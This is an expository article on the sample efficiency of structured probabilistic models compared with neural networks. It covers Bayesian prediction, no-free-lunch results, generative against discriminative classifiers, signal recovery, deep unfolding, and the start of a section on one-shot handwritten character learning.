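# When structured probabilistic models predict better than trained neural networks

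## Two ways to predict, and what each needs from data

Statistical prediction uses observed cases to estimate something about an unobserved one, such as whether a patient will return to hospital or where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. There are broadly two ways to build a system that does this. One is to write a structured model, a probabilistic model that describes how the data arise using named variables and stated dependencies between them, and then infer only what remains unknown. The other is to train a learned predictor, which is a neural network, a flexible function with many numbers called parameters that are adjusted until its outputs match a large set of examples.

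The two approaches differ most visibly in sample efficiency, meaning how few examples a method needs to reach a given accuracy. A structured model uses knowledge in place of some of the data, but that knowledge may be wrong. Most systems combine the two approaches. *Model-Based Deep Learning* (Shlezinger and Eldar, 2023), a signal processing textbook, places them at the ends of a continuous spectrum. From the structured end to the neural network end, methods become less specific to their task and have more parameters.

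### One success rate, estimated twice

A gardener plants five seeds of a new variety and four of them sprout. What is the probability that the next seed will sprout?

The structured solution starts from an assumption about the seeds: each one sprouts independently, with the same unknown probability θ. The probability of four sprouts and one failure, in a given order, is then θ⁴(1 − θ). Read as a function of θ, this expression is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under each hypothesis. The gardener also needs a prior, a distribution over θ that holds before any seed goes into the ground. Suppose that every value between 0 and 1 is equally probable. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over θ once the data are in:

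p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The posterior probability of a hypothesis is its prior probability times its likelihood, divided by the overall probability of the data D so that the posterior probabilities add up to one. For the five seeds, the rule gives 30 θ⁴(1 − θ). This curve peaks at 0.8 but is wide, with about an 11 per cent probability that the true rate is below one half.

Since many values of θ remain plausible, a prediction should not rest on one of them. The predictive distribution averages over them all, weighting each by its posterior probability:

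p(next | D) = ∫ p(next | θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The predicted probability that the sixth seed will sprout is 5/7, or about 0.71. With this flat prior, s successes in n trials always give a prediction of (s + 1)/(n + 2), as though the gardener had already watched one seed sprout and one fail. A prior based on more information has more influence on the prediction. If years of growing similar varieties suggest rates near 0.9, the gardener might choose a prior equivalent to twenty imaginary trials with eighteen successes, and the prediction becomes 22/25, or 0.88.

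A network with no prior, trained to make the same five outcomes as probable as possible, predicts 4/5, or 0.8, which is a reasonable estimate. But if all five seeds had sprouted, it would have predicted a probability of 1, where the flat prior gives 6/7. Estimating the rate to within 0.05 either way, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 250 trials if the true rate is near 0.8. The flat prior is worth two trials, so it barely reduces that number. On a problem with one unknown, the two approaches need about the same amount of data unless someone already knows something about the rate.

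The difference grows when the learner has to discover how many unknowns there are. Suppose each seed has a record of ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the tray was plastic and whether it was a weekday. The structured model ignores these because the gardener has judged them irrelevant. A learner with no assumptions must treat the 1,024 combinations as separate problems, and at 250 trials each it needs about a quarter of a million seeds. Real networks need far fewer because their design and training make them apply what they learn from one combination to similar ones, which assumes that similar combinations give similar results.

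### Why every method needs assumptions

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions by which a method prefers some answers to others that fit the data equally well. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show by counting that every method needs it. Of all the possible functions from n inputs to k outputs, kⁿ⁻ᵐ still fit once the outputs for m inputs are known. At any unseen input, equal numbers of these functions give each of the k possible answers, so a uniform prior over functions still assigns each answer probability 1/k, however much data has been observed.

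Their worked example uses the numbers 0 to 18. Given f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, most people would guess that f(0) = 0. But about 288 quintillion functions pass through these three points, and they are divided equally among the nineteen possible values of f(0). For example, the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (in arithmetic that wraps round at 19) fits all three points and gives f(0) = 9. The data alone therefore give no reason to prefer the straight line f(x) = x.

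Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) argue against the conclusion some readers have drawn from them, that all learning algorithms are equally good. They consider three bowls of oatmeal, eaten on successive mornings, each either tasty or not. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible algorithms for guessing each bowl from the earlier ones. Every algorithm is always right in exactly one history and always wrong in exactly one other, and its average error over the eight is one half. But they argue that giving all eight histories equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They also point out that many standard methods take both data and a model as inputs, and that such a method should be expected to do as well as possible relative to the model it is given. Prediction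 with a structured model works this way, and the model's bias is written out explicitly, so people can read and dispute it.

A network's bias is harder to see because it is spread across the architecture and training procedure, but it may suit real-world problems rather well. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum et al., 2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure and that neural networks' biases are well aligned with it. Ebtekar and colleagues would add that past success cannot be the ultimate justification for a bias, because learning which biases work is itself a learning problem, to which the same counting applies.

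Some of the bias in networks is deliberate. A convolutional network, a common architecture for images, applies the same small filter at every position, so it can recognize a pattern anywhere in an image after learning it in one place. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) presents a task on which a fully connected network, which doesn't share filters across positions, needs a number of examples that grows with the square of d, the number of input values, while the number a convolutional network needs doesn't grow with d at all. The task is artificial, built to make the gap provable, but it shows how much data one correct assumption can save. Structured models, in turn, usually still have something to fit from data, such as θ in the gardener's model.

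Built-in structure can also become a hindrance. Ebtekar and colleagues cite computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" that building in human ideas of how thinking works does not help in the long run. They note that image networks with even weaker built-in structure have since largely displaced convolutional ones. However, examples are plentiful in the field of images.

### Error from wrong assumptions and error from too few examples

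The trade can be put in a formula. Let R(n) be a method's average error after n examples, and R(∞) the error at which it would settle with unlimited examples. Let R* be the Bayes risk, the lowest average error that any method could reach on the problem; it is often above zero because outcomes are partly random. Then

R(n) − R* = [R(∞) − R*] + [R(n) − R(∞)]

As n grows, the error from too few examples, R(n) − R(∞), shrinks, but the error from wrong assumptions, R(∞) − R*, stays the same.

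The functions on 0 to 18 show how the two conflict. Only 361 straight lines exist on those numbers, and exactly one passes through the three points. Of the 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, nineteen fit. Someone who allows only lines has an answer immediately, but if the true function is a cubic, that answer will stay wrong however many examples they see. Someone who allows cubics needs another example to choose among the nineteen. A small set of candidates is also not necessarily a suitable one. As Ebtekar and colleagues stress, one can build a set of 361 cubics that includes the cubic above but not the line.

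Enough data can correct a mistaken prior. Suppose the seeds' true rate is 0.5 and the gardener holds the prior centred on 0.9. The prediction will average 0.82 after five seeds, 0.57 after a hundred and 0.51 after a thousand. A mistake in the likelihood is more serious. If seeds in one tray tend to fail together because the tray is damp, they are not independent, and a thousand of them will give a very precise estimate of the tray's rate but little information about the variety's. A model that assumes independence will then have a posterior for the variety's rate that is far too narrow. This mismatch between a model's assumptions and the process that produced the data is called misspecification. It often spoils calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

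Shlezinger and Eldar simulate recovering a signal of thirty numbers from noisy measurements. One estimator fitted a model of the measuring process and combined it with knowledge of how the thirty numbers vary together. In heavy noise, it had lower error than an estimator that learned to map measurements directly to the signal. The ranking reversed when the first estimator was built on the false assumption that the thirty numbers were uncorrelated. With more samples, the direct estimator's error approached the lowest achievable level, while the misspecified estimator's error stayed clearly above it.

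### Naive Bayes against logistic regression

The classic study of this trade-off is Ng and Jordan's *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001). A generative classifier models how inputs and labels arise together, then uses Bayes' rule to predict the label, while a discriminative classifier learns to predict the label directly from the input. At the time, most researchers thought discriminative classifiers were almost always better.

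Their generative example was naive Bayes, which can sort email into spam and other mail by which of n words each message contains. It estimates how often each word appears in each class, assumes that words occur independently within a class, and applies Bayes' rule. Each estimate is the same problem as the gardener's, and the usual formula is again (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is now the number of messages in the class. Their discriminative example was logistic regression, which gives every word a weight and tunes the weights so that the weighted sum predicts the class. It amounts to a neural network with a single unit. Both methods separate the classes with a linear boundary, but they choose that boundary differently.

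With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes. It converges on the best linear classifier, whereas naive Bayes may converge on a worse one if the words are not independent.

With limited data, the order can reverse. To come close to its final error, logistic regression needs a number of examples proportional to n, the number of features, while naive Bayes can need only a number proportional to log n. Naive Bayes makes separate estimates for each feature, and the chance that a given estimate is off by more than a fixed amount falls exponentially with the number of examples. A modest increase in examples is therefore enough to keep twice as many estimates accurate at once. Going from 100 features to 10,000 multiplies a linear requirement by 100 but only doubles a logarithmic one.

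Accurate estimates do not guarantee accurate predictions, however. Naive Bayes adds up one term per feature, and small errors in thousands of terms could tip the total across the boundary. For the logarithmic result to hold for prediction error, Ng and Jordan need most cases to lie well away from the boundary. They show that this follows, given enough features, under these conditions:

- Neither class is very rare, and no feature is almost always present or almost always absent within a class.
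- A fixed fraction of the features, rather than a handful, differ in frequency between the classes.
- The features are independent within each class, or at least their correlations are weak enough that the total does not vary too widely.

They then compared the methods on fifteen public datasets, averaging the results across 1,000 random splits into training and test cases. Naive Bayes usually predicted better with few training examples, and logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it as the number grew. In most of the exceptions, the dataset was too small for logistic regression to catch up. The crossing point is the number of examples at which a learned predictor matches a structured model, and for some signal problems it has an explicit formula.

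Xue and Titterington (2008) repeated the experiments in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"* and concluded that the two regimes "may not be so reliable". When the generative model treated measurements as uncorrelated within a class, it did better on small samples and logistic regression did better on large ones, on all eight datasets with continuous measurements. When the generative model estimated the correlations instead, it still beat logistic regression on small samples and roughly matched it on large ones. Much of its disadvantage on large samples therefore came from the false assumption of uncorrelated measurements, which the modeller could drop. They advise choosing between the models according to how much confidence one has in each model's specification, which is sensible but hard to turn into a procedure.

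Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extended the theory to many classes and tested it on image features from seven large pretrained vision networks. Naive Bayes approached its final error faster in every experiment, but it led on small samples in only about half of them, because fast convergence helps little if the final error is too high. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, from scratch on nine text-classification datasets, using from 128 examples up to the full set. The generative networks led on small samples at six and twelve layers but not at one, where every method was close to guessing on small samples and only the discriminative network improved with more data.

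That last study also shows that a generative model is not necessarily a structured one. A generative transformer models the whole text but assumes almost nothing specific about how the text arises, so it is a learned predictor and not a structured model. Ng and Jordan's proof of the logarithmic rate relied on a strong assumption, independence, so the rate does not carry over to every generative method.

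### New inputs and changed mechanisms

So far we have assumed that future cases resemble past ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a method learned from and the data it is used on. It takes two forms, and we should expect different results under each.

In one form of distribution shift, the inputs change but the mechanism doesn't. For example, a gardener who has studied how temperature affects sprouting in spring must now predict for July. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The distribution of the inputs X changes, but the distribution of the outcome Y for any given X stays the same. In the other form, the mechanism itself changes. For example, a fungus gets into the soil, and seeds at 15 degrees sprout less often than they used to.

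A structured model should predict well on new inputs if it describes the mechanism correctly. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves a precise version of this claim. If the true relation between X and Y belongs to the family of models being fitted, ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting on the old data alone is optimal up to a constant factor, so reweighting or any other correction can improve on it by at most that factor. The remaining error is roughly proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of old examples and the matrices I_S and I_T measure how much information the old and new inputs, respectively, give about the parameters. Without any shift, the trace equals the number of parameters. It becomes large when predictions in the new conditions depend on parameters that the old data barely constrain,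 for example if the spring was never warm enough to show where the temperature curve turns down.

The guarantee fails when the model is misspecified. A straight line may describe sprouting well between 8 and 15 degrees and badly at 30, and fitting it more precisely to the spring data will not help. Ge and colleagues show that giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new conditions can then work better. Their theorem does not inherently favor small models. They suggest that very large networks are flexible enough to count as approximately well specified, although by the same formula, they need far more data because they have so many parameters.

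No such theorem covers a changed mechanism, and a structured model fitted before the fungus arrived will be as wrong as a network. But the structured model may be easier to repair. If it has separate parts for temperature and soil, someone who knows about the fungus can refit the soil part from a few new trays and keep the rest. A network that has merged the two influences into one set of parameters has no obvious place to make that change.

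### Task data and pre-training data

"Needs little data" is ambiguous because "data" can mean task data, which are examples from the problem at hand, or pre-training data, which a network has trained on beforehand and which are usually a large general collection or a simulated one. A network that had already trained on thousands of other seed packets could make a good prediction from the gardener's five seeds, because it would have learned how much rates typically vary. It would need very little task data but a great deal of pre-training data. The gardener's informed prior also depends on earlier data, since the twenty imaginary trials are based on years of earlier seeds.

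In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares people with AI models to show how much data pre-training can use. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood. Leading AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls the gap close to a million-fold, which matches the upper part of that range; at ten trillion tokens it would be 50,000-fold.

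Patel's driving example depends on the same distinction. A teenager learns to drive with about twenty hours of task data, after sixteen years of moving about in the physical world. Patel estimates that, even counting those years, the teenager has used a thousand to ten thousand times less data than the self-driving systems of Waymo and Tesla.

The human genome is too small to hold a trained network, so evolution cannot have done our pre-training by passing one down. Patel notes that the genome holds about three gigabytes, of which one or two per cent codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution more probably supplied something like the settings and goals of the learning process, and each person does the learning within their lifetime. It could also have supplied assumptions, which can be very compact. The gardener's informed prior, for example,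 consisted of two numbers and carried as much weight as twenty trials. If so, part of the human advantage is a good inductive bias.

Patel also replies that even if trillions of tokens only stand in for evolution, a pre-trained model still needs large amounts of expert material for each new skill, while an educated person can learn a new programming language with far less. Patel doesn't expect larger models to close this gap. Even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed only about tenfold, according to the formula from a well-known study of how error falls with model size and data.

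Training a neural network can still be worthwhile even though it needs so much data. As Patel points out, a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses, so the inefficiency hardly matters for common tasks with abundant examples. It becomes a problem when the examples do not exist and nobody can produce them in quantity.

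## Recovering a signal when the measuring process is known

A telescope records a blurred and noisy version of the sky. Signal recovery means working back from such a recording to the original. It suits structured models because engineers often know how an instrument distorts what it measures. In simple cases, researchers can also calculate the lowest error that any method could reach, which makes comparisons between methods unusually clean.

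Write the original signal as a list x of d numbers and the recording as a list y of m numbers. For many instruments,

y = Ax + noise

Here A is a table of weights with m rows and d columns, and each row gives the weights that combine the signal's numbers into one measurement. If the instrument blurs a line of pixels, for example, each row mixes one pixel with its neighbours. A structured solver uses A directly, while a learned predictor without access to A has to learn how to recover a signal from its recording, using N examples of a signal paired with its recording.

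### The best estimate when A is known

Start with a single number. The signal x averages zero and has variance 1, and a sensor records y = ax plus noise of variance σ². We want the weight w that brings wy as close to x as possible. The average squared error is

w²(a² + σ²) − 2wa + 1

which is smallest at w = a/(a² + σ²). If a = 2 and σ = 1, the best weight is 0.4. Simply undoing the sensor would mean halving the reading, but part of any large reading is probably noise, so it pays to shrink the estimate a little further. Doing so lowers the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.20.

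For a signal of many uncorrelated numbers, each with variance 1, the same calculation gives the Wiener filter:

W* = Aᵀ(AAᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹

The estimate of the signal is W*y. The expression in brackets describes how the measurements vary. AAᵀ is the variation from the signal, including correlations between measurements that share parts of it. σ²I is the variation from noise, which is equally large in every measurement and uncorrelated between them. Multiplying by the inverse of the bracket removes double counting and gives less weight to combinations of measurements that are mostly noise. Aᵀ, which is A with its rows and columns swapped, then maps the result back to the parts of the signal that contributed to each measurement. With no noise and an invertible A, the whole expression reduces to the inverse of A.

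If the signal and the noise are both Gaussian, W*y is also the mean of the posterior, and no other method, linear or not, has a lower average squared error. Bayes' rule also gives the covariance of the error, Σe = I − W*A. The sum of its diagonal entries, tr(Σe), is the average squared error over the whole signal, called the Bayes risk. An engineer can compute it from A and σ before collecting any examples.

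### The cost of learning the same map from examples

Patel and Soltanalian (2026), in *The Structure Gap*, work out how much a learner loses if it has to do without A. Their learner is the simplest possible network, a single linear layer, fitted by least squares to N pairs of signals and recordings. The setting favours it, because the best possible answer is itself linear and the learner only has to find the right weights. If N is greater than m + 1, its expected error is

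tr(Σe) + m tr(Σe)/(N − m − 1)

The first term is the Bayes risk, which the Wiener filter attains with no examples at all. The second is the price of learning.

The second term comes from chance correlations in the training set. Each signal is the sum of W*y, the part that the measurements reveal, and a remainder e, which is independent of them. In a finite set of examples, e still correlates slightly with y by chance, and least squares fits its weights partly to those correlations. Each of the m measurements adds one weight per entry of the signal, and each of these weights can pick up this kind of error. Averaged over training sets, the added error is tr(Σe)/(N − m − 1) per measurement.

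As a proportion of the Bayes risk, the extra error is m/(N − m − 1). The noise level, the details of A and the length of the signal all cancel out. With 32 measurements, the learner's error is double the Bayes risk at 65 examples, 10 per cent above it at 353 and 1 per cent above it at 3,233. Cutting the extra error from 10 per cent to 1 per cent therefore takes about nine times as much data. The absolute size of the extra error does depend on noise. If the measurements determine the signal exactly, the Bayes risk is zero and so is the extra error.

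Patel and Soltanalian simulated the case d = m = 32 with σ = 0.70, and the learner's error followed the formula. The formula applies only to plain least squares. A learner that penalizes large weights would still have some extra error, but it can do better on small samples because the penalty is a mild assumption about the answer.

An earlier experiment by Dagès, Cohen and Bruckstein (2023), reported in *A model is worth tens of thousands of examples*, provides an independent check. They also recovered signals of 32 numbers from 32 measurements. Each signal varied smoothly, the instrument blurred neighbouring values together, and the noise had σ = 0.1. They trained a linear network and convolutional networks of one, two and three layers on 10 to 100,000 examples. The table shows the percentage by which each network's error exceeded the Wiener filter's, next to the percentage given by the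 formula. The formula still applies here because its derivation does not assume that the signal's numbers are uncorrelated.

| Training examples | Linear network | Formula for least squares | Three-layer convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32% | 48% | 182% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 3.3% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 1.6% |

The linear network did better than the formula at 100 examples, probably because Dagès and colleagues trained it by gradient descent for a limited time, which keeps weights small much as a penalty on large weights does. They also reported the median of the ten best runs out of fifty. At 1,000 examples the two figures were nearly equal. The convolutional network could represent the same solution but needed far more data, because training also had to rule out many nonlinear ones.

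Dagès and colleagues conclude that a structured model is preferable on this problem when fewer than 10,000 examples are available. That threshold depends on how close a network's error must come to the minimum. If an error 4 per cent above the minimum is acceptable, the linear network needs only about 1,000 examples, but the three-layer network needs more than 10,000.

### When the assumed A is wrong

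So far the solver has used the true A. If an engineer measured the instrument's blur badly, the solver would instead use a filter W′ built from an inaccurate A. Its error would then be the Bayes risk plus B, the average squared difference between W′y and W*y. B is the error from wrong assumptions, and it stays the same while the learner's extra error shrinks.

The crossing point follows from setting the two extra errors equal. This derivation is our own and does not appear in Patel and Soltanalian's paper:

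m tr(Σe)/(N* − m − 1) = B

N* = m + 1 + m tr(Σe)/B

With 32 measurements and B at 5 per cent of the Bayes risk, N* is 33 + 32/0.05, or 673. The slightly wrong solver predicts better than the learner below 673 examples and worse above that number. N* falls to 193 if B is 20 per cent of the Bayes risk, and to 65 if B equals the Bayes risk. N* always exceeds m + 1, and it grows without limit as the assumed A approaches the true one.

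How large B is for a given mistake depends heavily on the noise. Suppose the single sensor has a = 2 but the engineer believes a = 2.5. When σ = 1, the mistake raises the average error by only 7.6 per cent, and the learner needs 16 examples to overtake the solver. When σ = 0.1, the same mistake makes the error about seventeen times the minimum, and the learner needs only three examples. The more precise the instrument, the more accurate the model must be for the solver to outperform a learner with little data.

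The derivation assumes that the example pairs come from the real instrument. Often they cannot, since nobody has a sharp picture of the sky to pair with the blurred one, so engineers simulate the pairs instead. If the simulation uses the wrong A, more examples only bring the learner closer to the same wrong filter W′ that the solver uses, and it never reaches the crossing point.

Engineers can also estimate A from examples. Shlezinger and Routtenberg (2022), in *Discriminative and Generative Learning for Linear Estimation of Random Signals [Lecture Notes]*, compare two ways of using example pairs when the measuring process is linear but its weights are unknown. The generative estimator regresses recordings on signals to estimate A, then puts that estimate into the Wiener formula. The discriminative estimator, which is also the learner in Patel and Soltanalian's theorem, regresses signals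 on recordings and uses the result directly.

The direction of the regression affects how much data each estimator needs. The generative estimator becomes unstable when the number of examples is close to the length of the signal, while the discriminative estimator becomes unstable when the number of examples is close to the number of measurements. With five unknowns and 500 sensors, estimating A should therefore take far fewer examples than learning the inverse directly.

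The direction also explains why the error from misspecification persists even with more data. The discriminative estimator measures from data how the recordings vary, while the generative one calculates this variation by assuming that the recordings are Ax plus noise of a known size. If the instrument is nonlinear, that calculation stays wrong however well the regression fits. Shlezinger and Routtenberg show that, with unlimited data, the discriminative estimator still converges to the best linear estimate, while the generative one generally converges to a worse estimate.

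In the simulations, accurate prior knowledge helped most when the measurements alone could not determine the signal. With 100 examples and 28 measurements of a signal of 30 numbers, the generative estimator approached the minimum error as the noise fell, but the discriminative estimator did not. Knowledge of how the 30 numbers vary together made up for the two missing measurements. With 30 measurements, both estimators came close to the minimum error at low noise.

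### Finding disks and lines in images

The Wiener filter has a simple formula because its problem is linear. Dagès and colleagues also tried the nonlinear task of estimating the radius and centre of a single grey disk in a blurred, noisy image of 201 by 201 pixels. Their structured method, Pointflow, uses geometry rather than probability and involves no training. It scatters 200 points over the image and moves each one along a field of arrows computed from changes in brightness. Many points end up circling the disk's edge. Dividing the length of one of these loops by 2π gives the radius, and fitting a circle to the loop gives the centre.

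They compared Pointflow with three well-known image networks that they trained on the task, AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, after failing to get a small custom network to learn it. Pointflow's total squared error was 0.66. The best network reached 6.5 with 1,000 training images and 1.2 with 10,000. With 100,000 images, two networks overtook Pointflow: a VGG trained from scratch reached 0.42, and a ResNet first trained on photographs reached 0.51. For the radius alone, VGG was already ahead at 10,000 images, with an error of 0.11 compared with Pointflow's 0.26.

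Networks pre-trained on photographs still needed task data. With 100 disk images, pre-training cut VGG's error from 215 to 69 and AlexNet's from 291 to 66, but it raised ResNet's. Even the improved errors were about a hundred times Pointflow's. When Dagès and colleagues kept the pre-trained features fixed and trained only the final layers, no network's error fell below 40, even with 100,000 images. Features that distinguish objects in photographs apparently carry little information about exact positions and sizes.

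An extended version of the study, *A model is worth tens of thousands of examples for estimation* (2025), adds the task of deciding whether an image of random black and white dots contains a line. Networks needed thousands of examples to match the structured method on this task, and tens of thousands to match estimation methods. One likely reason for the difference is that a yes-or-no decision can be right even when the quantity behind it is quite inaccurate, as long as that quantity is on the right side of the threshold.

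All of these images came from the mathematical description that the structured methods rely on. Dagès and colleagues expect networks to need even more data on real problems, which are harder. They may be right about how networks learn, but the crossing point would not necessarily come later. On real images the structured method would also have an error B from wrong assumptions, which would move the crossing point earlier.

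### Problems with many separate cases

In some problems the right calculation differs from case to case. Patel and Soltanalian tested the recovery of sparse signals, in which only 4 of 64 numbers are nonzero, from 28 noisy measurements. Ordinary algebra cannot recover 64 unknowns from so few measurements, but sparsity makes it possible. If the four nonzero positions were known, a simple linear calculation would give their values. But there are 635,376 possible sets of four positions, and each requires a different calculation.

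Two standard solvers that used A and assumed sparsity had much lower errors than a dense network at every training size tested, although the network improved with more data. A learner that treated each set of positions as a separate problem would need nearly nine million random examples, on average, to encounter every set at least once. As with the gardener's 1,024 combinations, this is only the worst case.

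In one experiment, Patel and Soltanalian trained two networks on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. The networks had to decide whether a path leads from one given node to another. The training set was 16,384 graphs of 8 nodes, and the test graphs had up to 24. Half of the test cases had a path, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Method | Accuracy at 8 nodes | Accuracy at 24 nodes |
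|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 97.79% | 73.05% |
| Graph network | 99.97% | 95.48% |
| Exact search | 100% | 100% |

The dense network takes the whole table of links as one long list of inputs. The graph network applies the same learned rule at every node, passing information along the links. Exact search spreads outward from the starting node, one link at a time, until it reaches the target or runs out of nodes. The search works for any graph and needs no training.

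The size of the drop is partly due to the design of the test. Every graph occupied a table with room for 24 nodes, so the entries for the 16 missing nodes were always empty during training. The dense network therefore had no examples from which to learn what those entries mean. The graph network avoids this problem because its rule does not depend on a node's position in the table.

Patel and Soltanalian deliberately withhold structure from their dense baselines, as they acknowledge. They count graph networks, convolutional networks and any other network with suitable built-in assumptions as structured, and regard a success by one of them as support for their thesis. A network that closed the gap by using such assumptions therefore could not refute the thesis. The experiments clearly measure the value of correct structure, but they do not show how a classical solver would compare with the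 best network an engineer could design. In the graph test, a built-in assumption about links removed most of the loss without anyone writing down the search procedure.

### Turning a solver into a network

Many structured solvers repeat a short calculation, and an engineer can turn each repetition into a layer of a neural network. *Deep Unfolding* (Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for the iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), one of the sparse solvers in Patel and Soltanalian's test.

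ISTA looks for a signal that fits the measurements and has few nonzero entries. It does so by minimizing

½‖y − Ax‖² + ρ‖x‖₁

The first term is half the sum of squared differences between the actual measurements and those the signal x would produce. The second adds up the absolute sizes of the numbers in x, which favours signals with many zeros, and ρ sets how strongly. Starting from a guess, often all zeros, ISTA repeats four steps:

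1. Multiply the current guess by A to get the measurements it would produce.
2. Subtract these from the actual measurements.
3. Multiply the difference by Aᵀ and a step size μ, and add the result to the guess.
4. Move every number in the guess towards zero by μρ, and set it to exactly zero if it would cross over.

If μρ is 0.1, for instance, the last step turns 0.85 into 0.75 and 0.07 into 0. In one line, with T for the fourth step,

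next x = T(x + μAᵀ(y − Ax))

With a suitable step size, ISTA is guaranteed to approach the minimum, but it may take many iterations. The minimum may also not be the best estimate, because real signals are rarely sparse in exactly the assumed way and ρ usually has to be tuned by hand.

In 2010 Gregor and LeCun proposed a learned version called LISTA. It stops after a fixed number of repetitions, K, and replaces the calculation in the k-th one by

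next x = Tₖ(Uₖy + Vₖx)

The tables Uₖ and Vₖ and the threshold in Tₖ are now parameters, fitted by training all K layers together on examples. If every Uₖ is μAᵀ, every Vₖ is I − μAᵀA and every threshold is μρ, the network performs exactly K repetitions of ISTA. Training can therefore start from ISTA and improve on it, instead of starting from random weights.

LISTA's main advantage over ISTA is speed. ISTA's settings have to work however long it runs, whereas LISTA's parameters are tuned to give a good answer after a fixed number of layers, such as ten. Training on real signals can also compensate for some of the mismatch between the sparsity assumption and the data. If the true signals aren't available, an engineer can still train the network to minimize ISTA's objective, but the network then inherits that objective's faults.

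When the instrument changes, ISTA needs only the new A. LISTA can't be updated this way because training has merged A into the tables Uₖ and Vₖ, which also fit only one signal length and one number of measurements. LISTA's layers are also harder to interpret than they look. Shlezinger and colleagues point out that each may end up optimizing a different objective, so the network as a whole no longer solves a single stated problem. For 64 unknowns and 28 measurements, LISTA must also learn 5,889 parameters per layer, while ISTA has only μ and ρ to set.

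Engineers can train fewer parameters by keeping A fixed and learning only the step size for each repetition, which gives ten parameters for ten layers. Shlezinger and colleagues describe a system of this kind for directing radio beams. After training with one number of antennas, it often works with a different number without retraining, and it accepts new channel measurements in the same way as the original solver. At the other extreme, DeepSIC, a method for separating the signals of several radio users, replaces each repetition's internal calculations with small neural networks. It can handle channels that violate the original solver's linear, Gaussian assumptions, but it needs retraining or adaptation when the channel's statistics change. Its modules are separate, so engineers can retrain only some of them.

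Shlezinger, Whang and colleagues (2023), in the review article *Model-Based Deep Learning*, report that hybrids can typically learn from smaller training sets than generic networks. *TNet* (2021) tested a simpler hybrid, again on undoing a blur, that uses knowledge of the measuring process only during training, as an extra term in the training objective. With about 500 varied training examples, the hybrid nearly matched a classical solver, while an ordinary network would have needed far more than 5,000 to do the same. With less varied examples, neither network came close to the solver even at 5,000, and going from 1,000 examples to 5,000 barely helped.

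## Learning a handwritten character from one example

After seeing an unfamiliar letter once, most people can recognize it in someone else's handwriting and draw it themselves. One-shot classification means identifying new members of a category from a single example. This is hard for learned predictors, which usually train on many examples of each category. Structured models face a different difficulty, because nobody can describe how people write as exactly as an engineer can measure how a telescope blurs the sky.

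Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, wrote down an approximate description as a model called Bayesian Program Learning (BPL). They tested it on Omniglot, their dataset of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, including Hebrew, Korean and a script invented for the television show *Futurama*. People drew each character twenty times online with a mouse or trackpad, and the dataset records both the finished image and the movements that produced it. Thirty alphabets, with 964 characters, form a background set for training, and the other twenty are for testing.

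### A character as a small program

BPL represents a character as a short program for drawing it. The program consists of strokes, each running from the moment the pen touches the page to the moment it lifts. Strokes consist of sub-strokes, which are simple movements separated by brief pauses. To generate a new character, the model takes these steps:

1. Choose the number of strokes, then the number of sub-strokes in each. Characters with many strokes tend to have simpler ones.
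2. Choose each sub-stroke from a library of 1,250 basic movements. The probabilities depend on the previous movement, so familiar sequences such as right angles come up often.
3. Choose five control points and a size for each sub-stroke, which fix its exact curve.
4. Choose how each stroke relates to earlier ones. It begins somewhere along an earlier stroke with probability 50 per cent, at the end of one with 11 per cent, at the start of one with 5 per cent, and independently with 34 per cent.

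To produce one particular drawing of the character, the model runs the program with some variation. It shifts the control points and starting positions slightly, rescales and moves the whole drawing, and lays ink along the pen's path to give a black-and-white image. If ψ is the program, θ the details of one drawing and I the image, then

P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) P(θ | ψ) P(I | θ)

The first factor is a prior over characters. The second describes how much drawings of the same character differ, and the third is the probability of an image given the pen's path.

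Lake and colleagues designed the steps by hand and estimated their parameters from the background set. For example, they built the library by sorting about 55,000 recorded sub-strokes into clusters. To learn how much drawings vary, they fitted programs to background characters and refitted them to other drawings of the same characters.

### From an image back to a program

A test image doesn't include pen movements, so the model has to infer them from the ink. There are too many possible programs to check them all, so the search starts by thinning the lines to a width of one pixel and marking where they end or fork. It then traces random walks over this skeleton until each walk has covered every line. At a fork, the probability of a turn through angle a is proportional to exp(−λa), so a larger λ makes the walk more likely to go straight. Lifting the pen counts as a turn of 45 degrees, and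 retracing a line counts as a turn of 90 degrees.

The walks yield up to 150 candidate drawings. The model divides them into sub-strokes, scores them, and adjusts the most promising ones to fit the original image closely. For classification it keeps five programs, each with a weight w proportional to its probability. The probability that a second image I₂ shows the same character as the first image I₁ is then, in outline,

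P(I₂ | I₁) ≈ Σₖ wₖ max P(I₂ | θ) P(θ | ψₖ)

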